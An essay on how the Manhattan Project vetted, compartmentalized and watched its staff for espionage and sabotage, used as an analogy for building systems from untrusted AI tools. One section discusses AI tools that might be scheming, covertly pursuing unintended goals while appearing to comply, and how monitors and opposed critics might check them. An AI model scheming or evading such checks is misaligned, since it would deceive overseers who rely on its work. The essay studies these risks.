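# Espionage in the Manhattan Project and the use of untrusted contributors, human and AI

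## Building one system from the work of many contributors

The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The United States ran it with help from Britain and Canada, and General Leslie Groves, an Army engineer, took charge in September 1942. By the summer of 1945 it had produced two kinds of bomb. American aircraft dropped one on Hiroshima on 6 August and the other on Nagasaki three days later. The National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?* puts the death toll from the two bombings at more than 200,000 by the end of 1945.

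Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass worked at the Manhattan Project's weapons laboratory and passed its secrets to the Soviet Union, but the bombs they helped build still worked. Scientists and engineers now hand parts of their work to AI tools, and they can't always tell what goals those tools have. The Manhattan Project is an obvious comparison because its leaders also had to combine the work of contributors they could not fully know into one working system.

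### The layout of the project

An atomic bomb needs a material that can sustain a chain reaction, in which each splitting atom sets off others. The two candidates were uranium 235, a form that makes up less than one percent of natural uranium, and plutonium, a newly discovered element that a nuclear reactor could make from uranium. Both routes were expensive and unproven, so the project pursued both. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had argued in 1939 that nobody could build such a bomb without turning the United States into "one huge factory", and the National Park Service judges that he was essentially right.

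The University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory came first. Its physicists, who were studying reactors and the chemistry of plutonium, achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction in an experimental reactor on 2 December 1942, a date given in the American Institute of Physics' *The Manhattan Project and predecessor organizations*. Much of the staff then moved to the other sites, taking what they had learned with them.

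Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, enriched uranium, raising its share of uranium 235, and tried three technologies for this in parallel. It also had a small pilot reactor for plutonium. The full-sized reactors were at Hanford, in Washington State. Work on them began only about six months after the start of the pilot plant, so the builders had little experience from it to draw on.

The Los Alamos laboratory, on an isolated plateau in New Mexico, designed the weapons themselves under the direction of the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. The laboratory could use a fairly simple method for uranium, but in 1944 its scientists found that it would fail with plutonium. They turned to implosion, in which ordinary explosives squeeze the plutonium inward until a nuclear explosion begins. Oppenheimer had to reorganize the whole laboratory around implosion that August. Nobody was sure that it would work, so the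 project set off one complete device in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, in what became known as the Trinity test. This was an end-to-end test, meaning a trial of the complete system rather than its separate parts.

### Why no one person could check the work

President Harry Truman announced the bomb on the day of the Hiroshima attack. His statement, published by Teaching American History as *Press Release Alerting the Nation About the Atomic Bomb*, says that 125,000 people were employed at the peak of construction and that over 65,000 were still operating the plants. The National Park Service refers to hundreds of thousands of workers, presumably counting turnover and the many smaller sites. Truman thought the project's scale was a lesser achievement than "putting together infinitely complex pieces of knowledge held by many men" in different sciences, which he called the "greatest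 marvel".

Private companies did much of the work. *Statement on the Atomic Bomb by Secretary of War Stimson* (Stimson, 1945) names some of them. The chemical company du Pont designed, built and ran Hanford. At Oak Ridge, one firm designed a plant, a second built it and a third operated it. Chrysler, General Electric and Westinghouse supplied equipment, and "literally thousands of firms, both large and small" also contributed.

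No one had the training to check all this work, even with unlimited time. In the last year of the war, Los Alamos alone had seven divisions and more than fifty groups. The American Institute of Physics lists groups for machine computation, optics, procurement, health and the metallurgy of plutonium, among many others. An expert in one of these fields would have been a beginner in most of the rest.

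Secrecy made it harder to combine the contributors' work. Under the project's policy of compartmentalization, each person got only the information needed for their own job, and Stimson wrote that as a result "only a few highly placed persons" knew the entire story. Someone who doesn't know what a part is for can check it against a drawing but can't notice that the drawing is wrong. The rule also hindered the people at the center. According to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, Groves forbade discussion at Los Alamos of engineering details from Chicago and Oak Ridge, and of production schedules, although the laboratory badly needed both.

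The project was also rushed. Its leaders decided in December 1942 to build the large plants while, by Stimson's own account, many problems with the production methods were still unsolved. He called the decision a gamble. He also conceded that Congress had not been able to keep a close check on the spending, which reached some $1.95 billion by the middle of 1945. Instead, qualified scientists and industrial leaders had reviewed the key scientific phases "from time to time", and the people in charge took the rest of the work on trust.

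Here, a contributor is a person, a supplier or an AI tool whose work becomes part of a larger design. The integrator is whoever combines the contributions into one working system and is responsible for the whole. For the bomb itself, the integrators were Oppenheimer and his senior scientists, while Groves, above them, coordinated the entire project. An integrator at one level can be a contributor to the next. Hans Bethe, who led the Theoretical Division, integrated the results of eight groups and was in turn a contributor to Oppenheimer.

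*Rise of the HaCRS* (2017), a paper on finding security flaws in software with mixed teams of people and programs, uses the Manhattan Project's calculations as a model of such work. The leading scientists decided what needed calculating, and human "computers", people whose job was to do sums, carried out small pieces of it. The scientists then collected the answers and decided which were valid. Trust matters in that last step because an integrator has to judge work that somebody else did.

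### Honest faults, espionage and sabotage

Suppose an accountant copies a company's books and sells the copies to a rival. The company has suffered a real loss, but its books are still correct, and the directors can still use them to pay wages and taxes. If an accountant instead shows the books to nobody but secretly changes the figures, the company's secrets are safe, but any decision the directors base on those books may be a bad one.

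Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret, and integrity means that the work is what it is claimed to be. An accountant who copies secret records breaks confidentiality, while one who falsifies records breaks integrity. Protecting one does little for the other, because locking the filing cabinet won't correct a wrong total and checking every total won't reveal who has been copying the records.

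In a technical project, the copying accountant corresponds to espionage, which is secretly passing information to an outsider while leaving the work intact. The falsifying accountant corresponds to sabotage, which is deliberately making the work fail, mislead or arrive late. Integrity also suffers from honest faults, which are unintended errors and defects such as a mistyped figure or a bad weld. Honest faults are by far the most familiar problem, and engineers developed most of their checks to deal with them.

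A wrong number looks the same whether somebody mistyped it or planted it. Typing errors fall more or less anywhere, so checking a sample of the work will catch a share of them, but a saboteur chooses where to put the error and may know which places the auditor checks. Even a very good record of handling honest mistakes is therefore only partial evidence that a project can withstand sabotage.

Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass committed espionage, and their case is strong evidence that the project failed to keep its secrets. On its own, it is poor evidence on whether the project could have caught a physicist who handed in false results, because a spy who copies a design has no need to spoil it and some reason to want it to work.

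### The proposal to integrate narrow AI tools

A narrow AI tool is an AI system used for one bounded kind of task, such as simulating a part or checking a calculation. Some writers on AI safety have proposed using such tools for scientific work on the scale of the Manhattan Project. People would divide the work among many tools, check each piece, and combine the results themselves. No single AI system would hold the whole plan, so none would need the freedom to act on it. In one variant, people would ask for design tools instead of finished designs. For example, an AI system might write a simulator, and people would compare the simulator's predictions with measurements before relying on it.

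The best-known advocate of this approach is the engineer Eric Drexler. His 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, *Reframing Superintelligence*, described advanced AI as a large collection of services that perform tasks, rather than one opaque machine that improves itself. In a later essay, Drexler called this arrangement an "open agency", in which some models propose plans, others criticize and compare them, and other systems carry out parts of the chosen plan within a schedule and a budget. He had in mind jobs like building a factory or developing a drug, which already need many skills over a long time. *The Platform*, another of his essays, splits such jobs into design, development, production, deployment and adaptation. The first two stages form what engineers might call a design pipeline, the sequence of tasks that leads from an idea to a tested design.

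Parts of this are already ordinary practice. *Problem Reductions at Scale* (2026) describes a shared software library of "reductions", recipes for turning one hard computational problem into another. An expert proposes an addition, one AI agent writes it, a second agent reviews it, and a human maintainer decides whether to include it. Only people choose what to add, verify that the algorithm is correct, construct the standard examples, and authorize the final merge. Apart from constructing the examples, these are nearly the same jobs that the leading scientists did in the account of wartime computing.

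Dividing the work has drawbacks even when every contributor is willing and able. *Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) observes that handing an isolated part to AI makes that part more efficient but makes it fit the whole less well. It recommends that a person review the output against the goal of the whole task and then integrate it with the surrounding work. That person must understand the whole well enough to notice when a part doesn't fit.

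How long people will keep that role is uncertain. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) predicts that AI will first take over well-defined components of science, while people pose the questions, interpret the results and retain overall control. It predicts that AI will later take over some of those human tasks too. The proposal to have humans integrate the work may therefore be only a temporary arrangement, though it could last through some very consequential projects.

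Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubted in 2022 that the plan would work. He summarized it as having "humans + narrow AI services perform the pivotal act", where a pivotal act is a feat large enough to end the period of acute danger from AI. He argued that either the separate tools lack the core of intelligence and can't help with the hardest problems, or one of them has enough general ability to bring back the whole problem of controlling it. He also expected somebody's single, undivided AI system to become dangerous before the humans and their tools had finished.

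Drexler's essays acknowledge that "division of labor does not imply division of competence", and that very capable models could fill any or all of the roles. A system given a narrow assignment may therefore be capable of far more. Even a tool whose only job is to check a calculation could, in principle, be scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend while appearing to comply. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler's summary of his approach, responds to this risk by calling for competing proposals, and for critics and monitors in opposed roles. It holds that trustworthiness comes from this structure and not from guarantees about each component.

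The same essay notes that "no single person understands everything" in large human undertakings, yet spacecraft built by people reach the Moon. Apollo, NASA's Moon program of the 1960s and 1970s, and the Manhattan Project are the two precedents for integration on this scale. Both show that people can build a working system from more parts than any one of them could check.

It is less clear what the wartime calculations show about untrusted contributors. *Rise of the HaCRS* describes each arrangement with three letters, for who assigns the tasks, who carries them out and who selects the results, with H for a human and C for a computer. In this notation the wartime calculations were HHH, and the AI proposal is HCH. The notation shows that a computer replaces the humans in the middle, but it leaves out that most of those humans wanted the work to succeed.

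It is easy to assume without noticing that every contributor wants the work to succeed. Ought's *Factored Cognition*, a research project on solving hard problems through small contributions from agents "who don't know the big picture", starts from a thought experiment in which you have fifteen minutes and may delegate up to a hundred tasks to fast copies of yourself, who are as capable "and motivated" as you are. This is a fair simplification for studying how to divide a problem, but it excludes the possibility that an assistant wants the answer to be wrong.

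The Manhattan Project is a fairly good precedent for using AI tools if it succeeded mainly because of its structure, but an integrator of doubtful AI tools can take much less comfort from it if success depended mainly on contributors who wanted the product to work. Stimson praised the participants for "the very highest sense of national duty", though a victory announcement would include such praise in any case. The workers' ignorance is better evidence. According to the National Park Service, very few knew the true purpose of their work, but all of them knew that they were helping the war effort. A machinist at Oak Ridge who didn't know about the bomb could hardly want it to explode, but could still want to make a good part.

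## How the Manhattan Project decided whom to trust, 1942–1945

The Army benefited from the goodwill of people like the Oak Ridge machinist, but it didn't expect the same from everyone. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, a US government history, the project recruited so many thousands of people from such varied backgrounds that it was likely to hire some spies and saboteurs however good its checks were. Its leaders assumed that Germany, Japan, and even the Soviet Union would eventually find out about the project and then try to spy on it and sabotage it.

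The project still hired quickly. Groves recalled that every decision on security, including whom to clear, had to serve the "overriding consideration" of completing the bomb, and that "speed of accomplishment was paramount". A check strict enough to stop every disloyal person would also have delayed or excluded many loyal ones. So the project admitted people on incomplete evidence and then tried to limit what each could learn and pass on.

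### Checks before and after hiring

Clearance is official permission to see secret information, granted after a background check. The civilian committees that ran uranium research before the Army took over already required it for all their employees. The Army kept the requirement and built a much larger organization around it. Major John Lansdale, a lawyer in civilian life, ran a half-secret counterintelligence group from the Pentagon that in practice answered to Groves. He arranged for officers around the country to report directly to him, bypassing their own commanding generals. Around the start of 1944, Groves moved this work into the project, which eventually had eleven branch intelligence offices between New York and Pasadena.

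Employees first went through a routine check. If it suggested a risk, or turned up too little about the person, investigators did a more thorough one. Scientists who had recently come from abroad were typical cases, especially those from countries under German, Italian or Japanese control. Because trained scientists were scarce, the project's leaders weighed any risk against what the person could contribute to the bomb before deciding whether to clear them.

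People who had passed these checks still lived and worked under surveillance. The Department of Energy describes the security at Los Alamos. A woven-wire fence nine and a half feet high, with an alarm and 159 floodlights, surrounded the technical area, and a second fence enclosed the whole community. Everyone carried a pass. Senior scientific staff wore badges of one color, and clerks, construction workers and less important technical employees wore another. Some outlying test areas admitted only people whose names and badge numbers were on a list. From December 1943 censors read all private mail, and the residents knew it. The security office also reviewed telegrams and listened to some long-distance calls. Until the autumn of 1944 residents could leave the immediate area only in an emergency, and after that Santa Fe and Albuquerque were still off limits for ordinary trips.

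The most important scientists had bodyguards, who also worked as their drivers to hide their purpose. Security staff checked about 370 newspapers and 70 magazines for any mention of the project, and in June 1943 the government's Office of Censorship asked editors and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy.

Nearly all of this protected the confidentiality of the work and not its integrity.

### Oppenheimer's clearance

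Groves put Oppenheimer in charge of Los Alamos in February 1943, knowing that he held only an interim clearance from the civilian agency that had previously run the work. The project's scientific leaders also knew his history. In the 1930s he had been attracted to several Communist-front organizations and had given money fairly regularly to causes the Communist Party supported. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, he never joined the party, but his wife, brother and sister-in-law were former Communists. He kept giving to Spanish war relief through party channels until the spring of 1942, when he was already working on the bomb.

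In 1943 Lieutenant Colonel Boris Pash, an Army counterintelligence officer, investigated suspected Soviet espionage at the Radiation Laboratory in Berkeley, California. Several of his suspects were known or thought to be associates of Oppenheimer. On 29 June Pash reported that Oppenheimer "may still be connected with the Communist Party" and set out three options. The Army could replace Oppenheimer as soon as possible, or train a deputy who could take over. Alternatively, Groves could call him to Washington, tell him that the government knew all about his affiliations, and warn him that it would tolerate no leaks.

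Pash recommended the warning. He expected Oppenheimer to cooperate with any plan that left him in charge, because Oppenheimer would want to protect his own future and the great honor he would receive if the bomb succeeded. Pash also proposed giving him two bodyguards who would supposedly protect him from enemy agents but would secretly keep a check on him.

So a security officer who thought the director might still be a Communist was willing to rely on the director's ambition. Ambition is a better reason to trust someone's work than to trust him to keep secrets, at least if he doesn't expect to be caught revealing them.

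After a quick visit to Los Alamos, Groves directed on July 15 that Oppenheimer should have his clearance. A few days later he ordered his staff to issue it without delay, "irrespective of the information which you have concerning Mr. Oppenheimer". He called Oppenheimer "absolutely essential to the project". Four years later Groves told the Secretary of War that no agency responsible only for military security would have cleared Oppenheimer. Groves had studied the record himself, concluded that Oppenheimer was "fundamentally a loyal American citizen", and judged that his potential value justified the remaining risk of employing him.

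Oppenheimer tested that judgment almost at once. In late August he told Pash that a friend on the University of California staff had been acting as a go-between for Radiation Laboratory employees and Soviet representatives, but he refused to name the friend until Groves ordered him to. The friend was Haakon Chevalier, a professor of Romance languages. The Center considers it unlikely that Chevalier passed on any secrets, but the university soon dismissed him, while Oppenheimer remained director.

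### How Fuchs was cleared

Groves knew what was in Oppenheimer's file when he overrode it, but the Americans never saw the equivalent evidence about Fuchs.

Fuchs had fled from Germany to Britain in 1933. The physicist Rudolf Peierls, himself a refugee from Germany, recruited him to his team in Birmingham. According to a British government history page, *What's the Context?* (2020), Britain cleared Fuchs to work from 1941 on its atomic project, code-named Tube Alloys. In *'What did you do to them Klaus?'*, Kassimeris and Price (2023) use the files of MI5, the British security service, to show that it had concerns about Fuchs and that Peierls vouched for him. They also note that Britain cleared a significant number of wartime scientists with Communist sympathies whom it would have turned down in peacetime.

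As a compromise, the authorities at first told Peierls not to let Fuchs know what the work was about, according to his recollection quoted in Spartacus Educational's *Klaus Fuchs*. Peierls answered that Fuchs would be useless to him without knowing exactly what they were trying to do, and that there was "no half-way house". A theoretical physicist couldn't work from a drawing of one part, as a machinist could, so the authorities had to either tell Fuchs everything or do without him. They eventually cleared him.

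The warnings about Fuchs went back to 1934, when the German consul in Bristol told the local chief constable that Fuchs had been a Communist. Reynolds (2003), in *How atom spy slipped security net*, a BBC report on newly released MI5 files, found no sign that anyone in Britain had looked into the claim. The information came from the Gestapo, and British officials suspected the Nazis of smearing a refugee. Officials raised doubts about Fuchs at least four times, and each time the only question they seriously pursued was whether he was politically active in Britain. In 1941, for example, MI5 asked the chief constable of Birmingham whether Fuchs had come to notice because of his politics, and was told he had not.

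This was a poor test because a competent spy would avoid political meetings, so MI5 should have expected Fuchs to live quietly whether or not he was spying. One of its officers, A. d'Arcy Hughes, made nearly this point when he argued that a man like Fuchs was unlikely to cause trouble but might well be passing on information. His colleague Daphne Bosanquet, who had the results of a two-week check on Fuchs's mail, thought it unlikely that Fuchs was in touch with "anyone of interest", though by then Fuchs had been in contact with the Soviet embassy for more than a year.

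Fuchs went to America in 1943 with the British mission, the scientists Britain sent to join the American project. Major Garrett of MI5 thought Fuchs was "rather safer in America", where he would find it hard to meet Communists. In 1944 Garrett advised against mentioning Fuchs's "proclivities" to the American authorities.

*Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), compiled by the staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy a year after Fuchs went to prison, records that Britain certified him as trustworthy and that the Army accepted this "without further inquiry". The Army had written assurances for him and for two other scientists who came under British sponsorship, Bruno Pontecorvo and Allan Nunn May. It didn't ask what evidence or procedure the assurances were based on, because the United Kingdom was a sovereign nation. It also couldn't easily have checked Fuchs itself, because he had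 spent most of his life in what was now enemy territory. The FBI had no responsibility for investigating the project's staff until 1947.

The committee's staff blamed the pressures of war and of a three-nation partnership more than any single official. They wrote that American scientists almost unanimously believed the project could not have finished in the time available without British and Canadian colleagues. If so, rejecting British guarantees would have risked delaying the project. But the Army could have accepted the scientists and still asked to see Britain's reasons for trusting them. MI5 files released later showed that there had been doubts.

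American vetting had its own failures. Greenglass was a native-born citizen who had joined the Young Communist League in New York at sixteen, and the Army still sent him to Los Alamos in the summer of 1944.

### The need-to-know rules

Because clearance was bound to let some of the wrong people in, the project also restricted what each cleared person could know. Its regulations, as quoted by the National Counterintelligence Center, allowed a person to have classified information only if he needed it for his job, and only as much of it as was "necessary for him to execute his function". Employees were to work in small teams, each on its own part of the job, and could not inspect or discuss other teams' work.

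Civilian administrators had applied compartmentalization mainly to research, but the Army extended it to almost everything. It broke up the blueprints of the production plants so that no single reader could learn much about the whole. Equipment suppliers could not make and assemble an item in the same place, and plant managers split their orders for raw materials among several firms to hide what the materials were for. At one of the Oak Ridge plants, officials gave workers a plausible but false account of the process and its product.

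The same principle governed exchanges between laboratories. In June 1943 Groves met Oppenheimer and Arthur Compton, who directed the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, to agree on what the two laboratories could share. They decided to allow only information that would "benefit work at both Chicago and Los Alamos". Taken literally, this excluded anything that only one laboratory needed. The agreement ruled out exchanges about production reactors, military weapons and the timing of various developments. It named the individuals who could take part, and limited them to formal reports, secret letters, and visits or conferences. To discuss the most sensitive or doubtful matters, Oppenheimer or a designated group leader had to go to Chicago.

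The agreement's stated purpose was still to keep the exchange of information "as rapid and effective" as possible. Groves's science adviser, the physicist Richard Tolman, worried that the rules might prove too strict. Within weeks, the poor links between Los Alamos and the other sites troubled both Oppenheimer and the physicist Edward Teller, who was working there part-time.

Compartmentalization greatly reduced the number of people who could do serious damage. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated that around 200,000 people took part in the American, British and Canadian work, and that only a few hundred could have given the Soviet Union sweeping and vital information. A spy needed technical training as well as access, because most employees could not have understood the main secrets or explained them to anyone. As far as the committee could tell, Soviet intelligence had largely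 ignored ordinary workers and concentrated on this small group.

The rule had the least effect on the same few hundred people, because their jobs required access to so much. The committee thought that security officers should ideally have concentrated on screening them, but the officers had to spread their effort across every employee, however little each one knew, to hide the project's existence from Germany and Japan.

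Security officers also found it hard to explain to workers why they should keep quiet, because the reason was itself secret. They had to ask workers to accept the need for silence largely on faith, out of patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers at the front. The project's leaders depended on most people being loyal, though they didn't believe everyone was.

### The weekly colloquium at Los Alamos

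Los Alamos could not work entirely by these rules. Its scientists were designing something nobody had built before, and they often couldn't tell in advance whose knowledge would solve a problem. Groves had wanted a military laboratory with the scientists in uniform. Oppenheimer didn't much mind the uniforms, but many of the people he wanted to recruit did, and Groves backed down. Oppenheimer did insist on free communication inside the laboratory, and in return he accepted tight controls on what information left it.

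By June 1943 Oppenheimer had turned this bargain into a policy, which the Department of Energy describes. Written material was open to anyone whom it would help to work more effectively or keep secrets more easily. A group leader could let somebody see a specific item. A division leader could recommend any cleared person for general access, and the library kept a list of those who had received it. The only rule about conversation was that people should think before they spoke. In *Documents from Restricted Data*, the historian Wellerstein describes Oppenheimer's memo on the subject as an attempt at a middle ground between the total exchange most of the scientists preferred and Groves's "stifling compartmentalization".

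The laboratory also started a technical colloquium, soon held weekly, where scientists discussed the work across divisions. It was one of Oppenheimer's main ways of coordinating the work, because he could present a problem to people from all over the laboratory at once.

Groves complained that the meetings involved too much talk about the project as a whole, and Oppenheimer replied that they were good for morale. According to the Nuclear Museum, Oppenheimer also considered such exchanges essential for solving difficult problems. The two men compromised by admitting the scientists and excluding technicians and other employees. The stricter rule still applied everywhere else in the project.

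The terms of the compromise admitted scientists like Fuchs and Hall but excluded Greenglass, a machinist, who understood the physics least of the three spies. There was no obvious way to do better, because the people whose ideas Oppenheimer most wanted to hear would also learn the most by listening.

### The dispute over compartmentalization

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist who had pressed for an American atomic program since 1939, was one of the policy's fiercest critics. After the war he told a congressional committee that compartmentalization had kept the scientists from realizing they might produce enough uranium 235 for bombs. "We could have had it eighteen months earlier," he said. He explained that nobody had connected the relevant facts because they were in different compartments.

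Szilard's eighteen-month delay is an estimate of what would have happened under different rules, and it would be hard to check. If he was right, the delay was enormous for a project that lasted about three years under the Army. He also said that the policy had not even kept secrets very well, since "significant matters gradually leak through anyway". Both complaints can be true only if the information leaked too slowly to help the scientists who needed it.

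Edward Condon, an American physicist who came to Los Alamos from Westinghouse, left after a month. He found the security policy morbidly depressing and compared working under it to doing a very hard job "with three hands tied behind your back". British visitors in late 1942 thought the Americans had already taken compartmentalization too far for efficient work, and were surprised to learn that Groves planned more of it. They found that their hosts used it as an excuse not to tell them things.

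Other critics were milder. Compton suggested in December 1942 that more responsible people should be exempt from the rules. James Franck, a German-born physicist on the project, conceded in September 1945 that the Army officers had been unrelenting about secrecy and "had to be". He still thought the country had paid a "stiff price" in wasted talent and lost time.

Groves never accepted that compartmentalization involved a trade-off between security and efficiency. He called it "the very heart of security" and claimed that it also made the project more efficient by making people "stick to their knitting" instead of satisfying their curiosity.

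Groves's need-to-know rule works well if somebody can say beforehand what each job requires. That was probably true for a contractor making pumps, who lost little by not knowing what they were for. But Szilard was complaining about cases in which two facts mattered only in combination and no one yet knew that they belonged together. Groves was responsible for plants and suppliers as well as laboratories, while his critics were mostly research scientists, so both sides may have been right about the part of the project they knew best.

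The historian Stanley Goldberg started from the usual picture of Groves as a bumbling officer obsessed with procedure, but according to Isenstein (1995), in *Who Was the Man Behind the Manhattan Project?*, his research persuaded him that Groves "was a genius at putting large organizations together". In this account, Groves divided a seemingly endless set of tasks into manageable pieces and then reassembled them. Goldberg (1995), in *Groves and the Scientists*, argued that Groves understood that the scientists' contribution was crucial but was only one of many critical components, which popular histories tend to miss.

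Goldberg's view helps explain why Groves put so little weight on the scientists' discomfort, but it doesn't show that compartmentalization saved time. The project succeeded in less than three years with the policy in place, and we can't know how long it would have taken without it. Some claims about Groves's secrecy go too far. Isenstein writes that Groves kept even the president uninformed, but when the project needed at least $600 million for the 1945 fiscal year, its leaders consulted President Roosevelt, who told them to brief congressional leaders.

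### What the investigators found

According to the Army's own history of the project, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*, agents handled more than 1,000 general investigations of subversion and over 1,500 cases in which secret information had reached unauthorized people. They also handled about 100 cases of suspected espionage and about 200 of suspected sabotage.

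Most of the 1,500 leaks were accidents. The Army's historians called them "loose talk" or leakage cases. An employee who caused one usually got a reprimand, a reminder about the Espionage Act and a warning not to do it again. Some leaks had nothing to do with employees. In 1943 several Protestant ministers in the South preached sermons comparing the energy in uranium 235 with the far greater power of God. Investigators traced the idea to a pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago and decided it was harmless.

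Careless people were much easier to find than spies. Night patrols at Los Alamos collected about thirty documents a week that scientists had forgotten to lock away. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy pointed out that Fuchs, by contrast, had a reputation for following the security rules scrupulously. The Army could learn something about a person's habits from his record of obeying the rules, but very little about his loyalty.

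The Army used more aggressive methods when it suspected espionage. As cases increased in 1943, Groves had counterintelligence staff take undercover jobs in the project's offices, laboratories and plants, where they set up listening posts and searched personnel records. Separate squads followed suspects with telephoto cameras and hidden recorders. Their members posed as electricians, painters and gamblers. According to the Federation of American Scientists, one agent worked as a hotel clerk for more than two years.

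These investigations caught people at two laboratories. In 1943 the FBI and the Army identified employees at the Berkeley laboratory who were passing information through Communist Party members to the Soviet vice consul in San Francisco. The laboratory dismissed them, and the Army drafted those it could into harmless posts where it could watch them. In the spring of 1944 the FBI discovered a Soviet agent with contacts inside the Metallurgical Laboratory, which dismissed the employees involved. One of them, a reserve officer, had already left for a military post in northern Canada with highly classified papers in his baggage. Security officials had the papers confiscated and sent him to the Pacific.

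The National Counterintelligence Center presents these cases as established fact, but in 1951 the Joint Committee still listed the alleged Communist cell at Berkeley among charges that nobody had proved in court. Officials usually removed the suspect quietly, which protected the project without establishing exactly what the person had done.

Later accounts sometimes treat the 100 suspected espionage cases as confirmed. The Center itself writes that investigations turned up "only about one hundred instances of such activity", omitting the word "suspected". Some of the suspicions were surely mistaken, and the total leaves out spies who went unsuspected during the war, such as those at Los Alamos.

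The figure of 200 suspected sabotage cases calls for even more caution. The Army investigated every breakdown, fire or accident that had no obvious normal cause, so a faulty machine could be enough to open a case. Investigators never definitely traced any of the cases to an enemy agent.

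## How the Manhattan Project looked for sabotage and faulty parts, 1942–1945

The Army took suspected sabotage seriously because the production plants depended on long chains of closely related processes, where one stopped machine could hold up many others and any unplanned delay could be disastrous. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, Groves ordered his staff to report any suspicion of sabotage to him immediately. Agents constantly watched the processes most likely to attract a saboteur, and other security staff regularly inspected each site for weaknesses.

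Agents usually couldn't tell whether someone had broken a machine on purpose until engineers had worked out why it stopped. The search for sabotage therefore relied heavily on ordinary fault-finding.

### The failed magnets at Oak Ridge

One of the Oak Ridge plants, code-named Y-12, used huge magnets to separate uranium 235 from the rest of the uranium. Its machines stood in large ovals known as racetracks. The physicist Ernest Lawrence had developed the method at Berkeley, but nobody had tested it in a pilot plant. According to a Department of Energy history of the project (2010), Groves stunned the contractors in January 1943 by demanding that the first racetrack be running by 1 July.

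Workers were still testing the racetrack in late October. According to Y-12's *Construction of Building 9201-1 (Alpha 1)*, the electrical resistance between the magnet coils and the ground was far lower than expected, a sign of poor insulation. Vacuum tanks leaked, and cooling oil spilled onto the floor through failed welds. After weeks with hardly a steady beam, the staff shut the racetrack down in early December and opened a few of the coils. They found that rust and other sediment in the cooling oil had bridged the gaps between the coils' metal bands and caused short circuits.

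Groves came to inspect the magnets on 15 December and immediately sent them back to their manufacturer, Allis-Chalmers, which cleaned them and rewound them with wider spacing. At Oak Ridge, crews removed the oil pipes already installed for the next racetracks, cleaned off the rust in a specially built plant, and added filters. Groves thought the failure "entirely inexcusable". He also learned that Lawrence had already had similar trouble with one of his research machines.

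Two former FBI agents investigated whether a saboteur was responsible and found no evidence of it, according to the Y-12 historian Ray Smith. Groves wrote in a memoir, quoted in Isegoria's *The demands for copper to be used in defense projects far exceeded* (2025), that he was certain there had been no sabotage. The repairs support him. Crews had to clean rust out of pipes for racetracks that had not yet started up, and the plant's hurried construction could easily explain the rust.

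Although the fault was not sabotage, the review led Groves to realize that an employee in one particular job could have deliberately put a whole section of a racetrack out of action. He stationed counterintelligence agents there at once.

The National Counterintelligence Center's account of the case probably errs in crediting "Kellex engineers" with taking the magnet apart. Kellex designed K-25, a different Oak Ridge plant that used a different process, and it isn't listed among Y-12's five main industrial contractors: Allis-Chalmers (magnets), Westinghouse (mechanical parts), General Electric (electrical equipment), Stone and Webster (construction), and Tennessee Eastman (running the plant). The Center also blames the dirt on the manufacturer's low standards of cleanliness, but the rusty pipes suggest that at least some of it came from Oak Ridge. These details would have mattered in a real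 sabotage case, because investigators would have needed to know who had handled the part.

Copper was scarce, so the Army made the coils from silver borrowed from the US Treasury, and guards watched the metal throughout its processing. Groves recalled losing only 0.035 percent of the silver, which was worth more than $300 million. But the guards were there to prevent theft and had no reason to check the coils for dirt.

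The second racetrack started up in mid-January 1944 and did little better than the first. A mouse got into the vacuum system and held up production in one unit for several days, until workers opened it and found fur and a tail. Nobody learned how the mouse got in. A bird perched on an outside wire and short-circuited the electrical system, which disrupted normal operation in an entire building for several days. The first four racetracks didn't run together until April, four months late. With so many accidental failures, an investigator could easily have missed a deliberate one that delayed production by only a few days.

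### The nails in the power cables

While K-25 was under construction, inspectors discovered that somebody had deliberately driven nails through the rubber coverings of vital electric cables running underground from the power plant to the main production plant. Investigators never found out who did it. The National Counterintelligence Center writes that the evidence pointed strongly to disgruntled employees, but it doesn't describe that evidence.

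Kenneth Nichols, the Army engineer who oversaw Oak Ridge and Hanford, gave a similar account in 1965, in the Nuclear Museum's *General Kenneth Nichols's Interview*. He said he knew of no sabotage by enemy agents, but there had been "some sabotage by disgruntled employees".

TIME reported FBI figures showing 90 convictions for sabotage in the United States in a single year of the war. The FBI had no evidence that a foreign power had directed any of these acts, and attributed almost all of them to malice, spite or pranks.

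The project's background checks concentrated on political loyalty. Even a perfect check of that kind would have missed a worker who wanted their country to win the war but developed a grudge against a foreman after being hired. The inspectors at K-25 could find the nails without knowing anyone's motives.

### What the official finding covers

The National Counterintelligence Center concludes that the war years saw "no definitely established incidents of sabotage traceable to enemy agents". This is narrower than a finding of no sabotage. It doesn't cover the nails, if disgruntled employees were responsible, or any suspicious failure that investigators could not explain. It also wouldn't cover sabotage by Soviet agents if "enemy" has its usual wartime meaning, because the Soviet Union was an ally. The Center writes that most suspicious cases "probably" had a cause other than enemy sabotage.

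An enemy attack interrupted production once, though no enemy agent was involved. On 10 March 1945 a Japanese balloon carrying bombs drifted into a power line in the Pacific Northwest and caused a surge on the line that supplied Hanford. Automatic safety devices briefly shut down all three reactors. The bombs didn't explode, and Japan doesn't appear to have been aiming at Hanford.

The Center goes further and calls the project's protection against sabotage successful. The record is weak evidence for that, partly because the same security forces didn't catch a single spy at Los Alamos (Wellerstein, *Why spy?*, 2015). Nichols knew of no major spy incident at Oak Ridge or Hanford, but cautioned that there could have been some. Smith names two spies who worked at Oak Ridge, Al Slack and George Koval.

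Still, a service that is bad at catching spies might be fairly good at catching saboteurs, because a dead cable is much easier to notice than a copied report. The project's failure to catch spies gives more reason to worry about sabotage that did too little damage to stand out from the plants' everyday problems.

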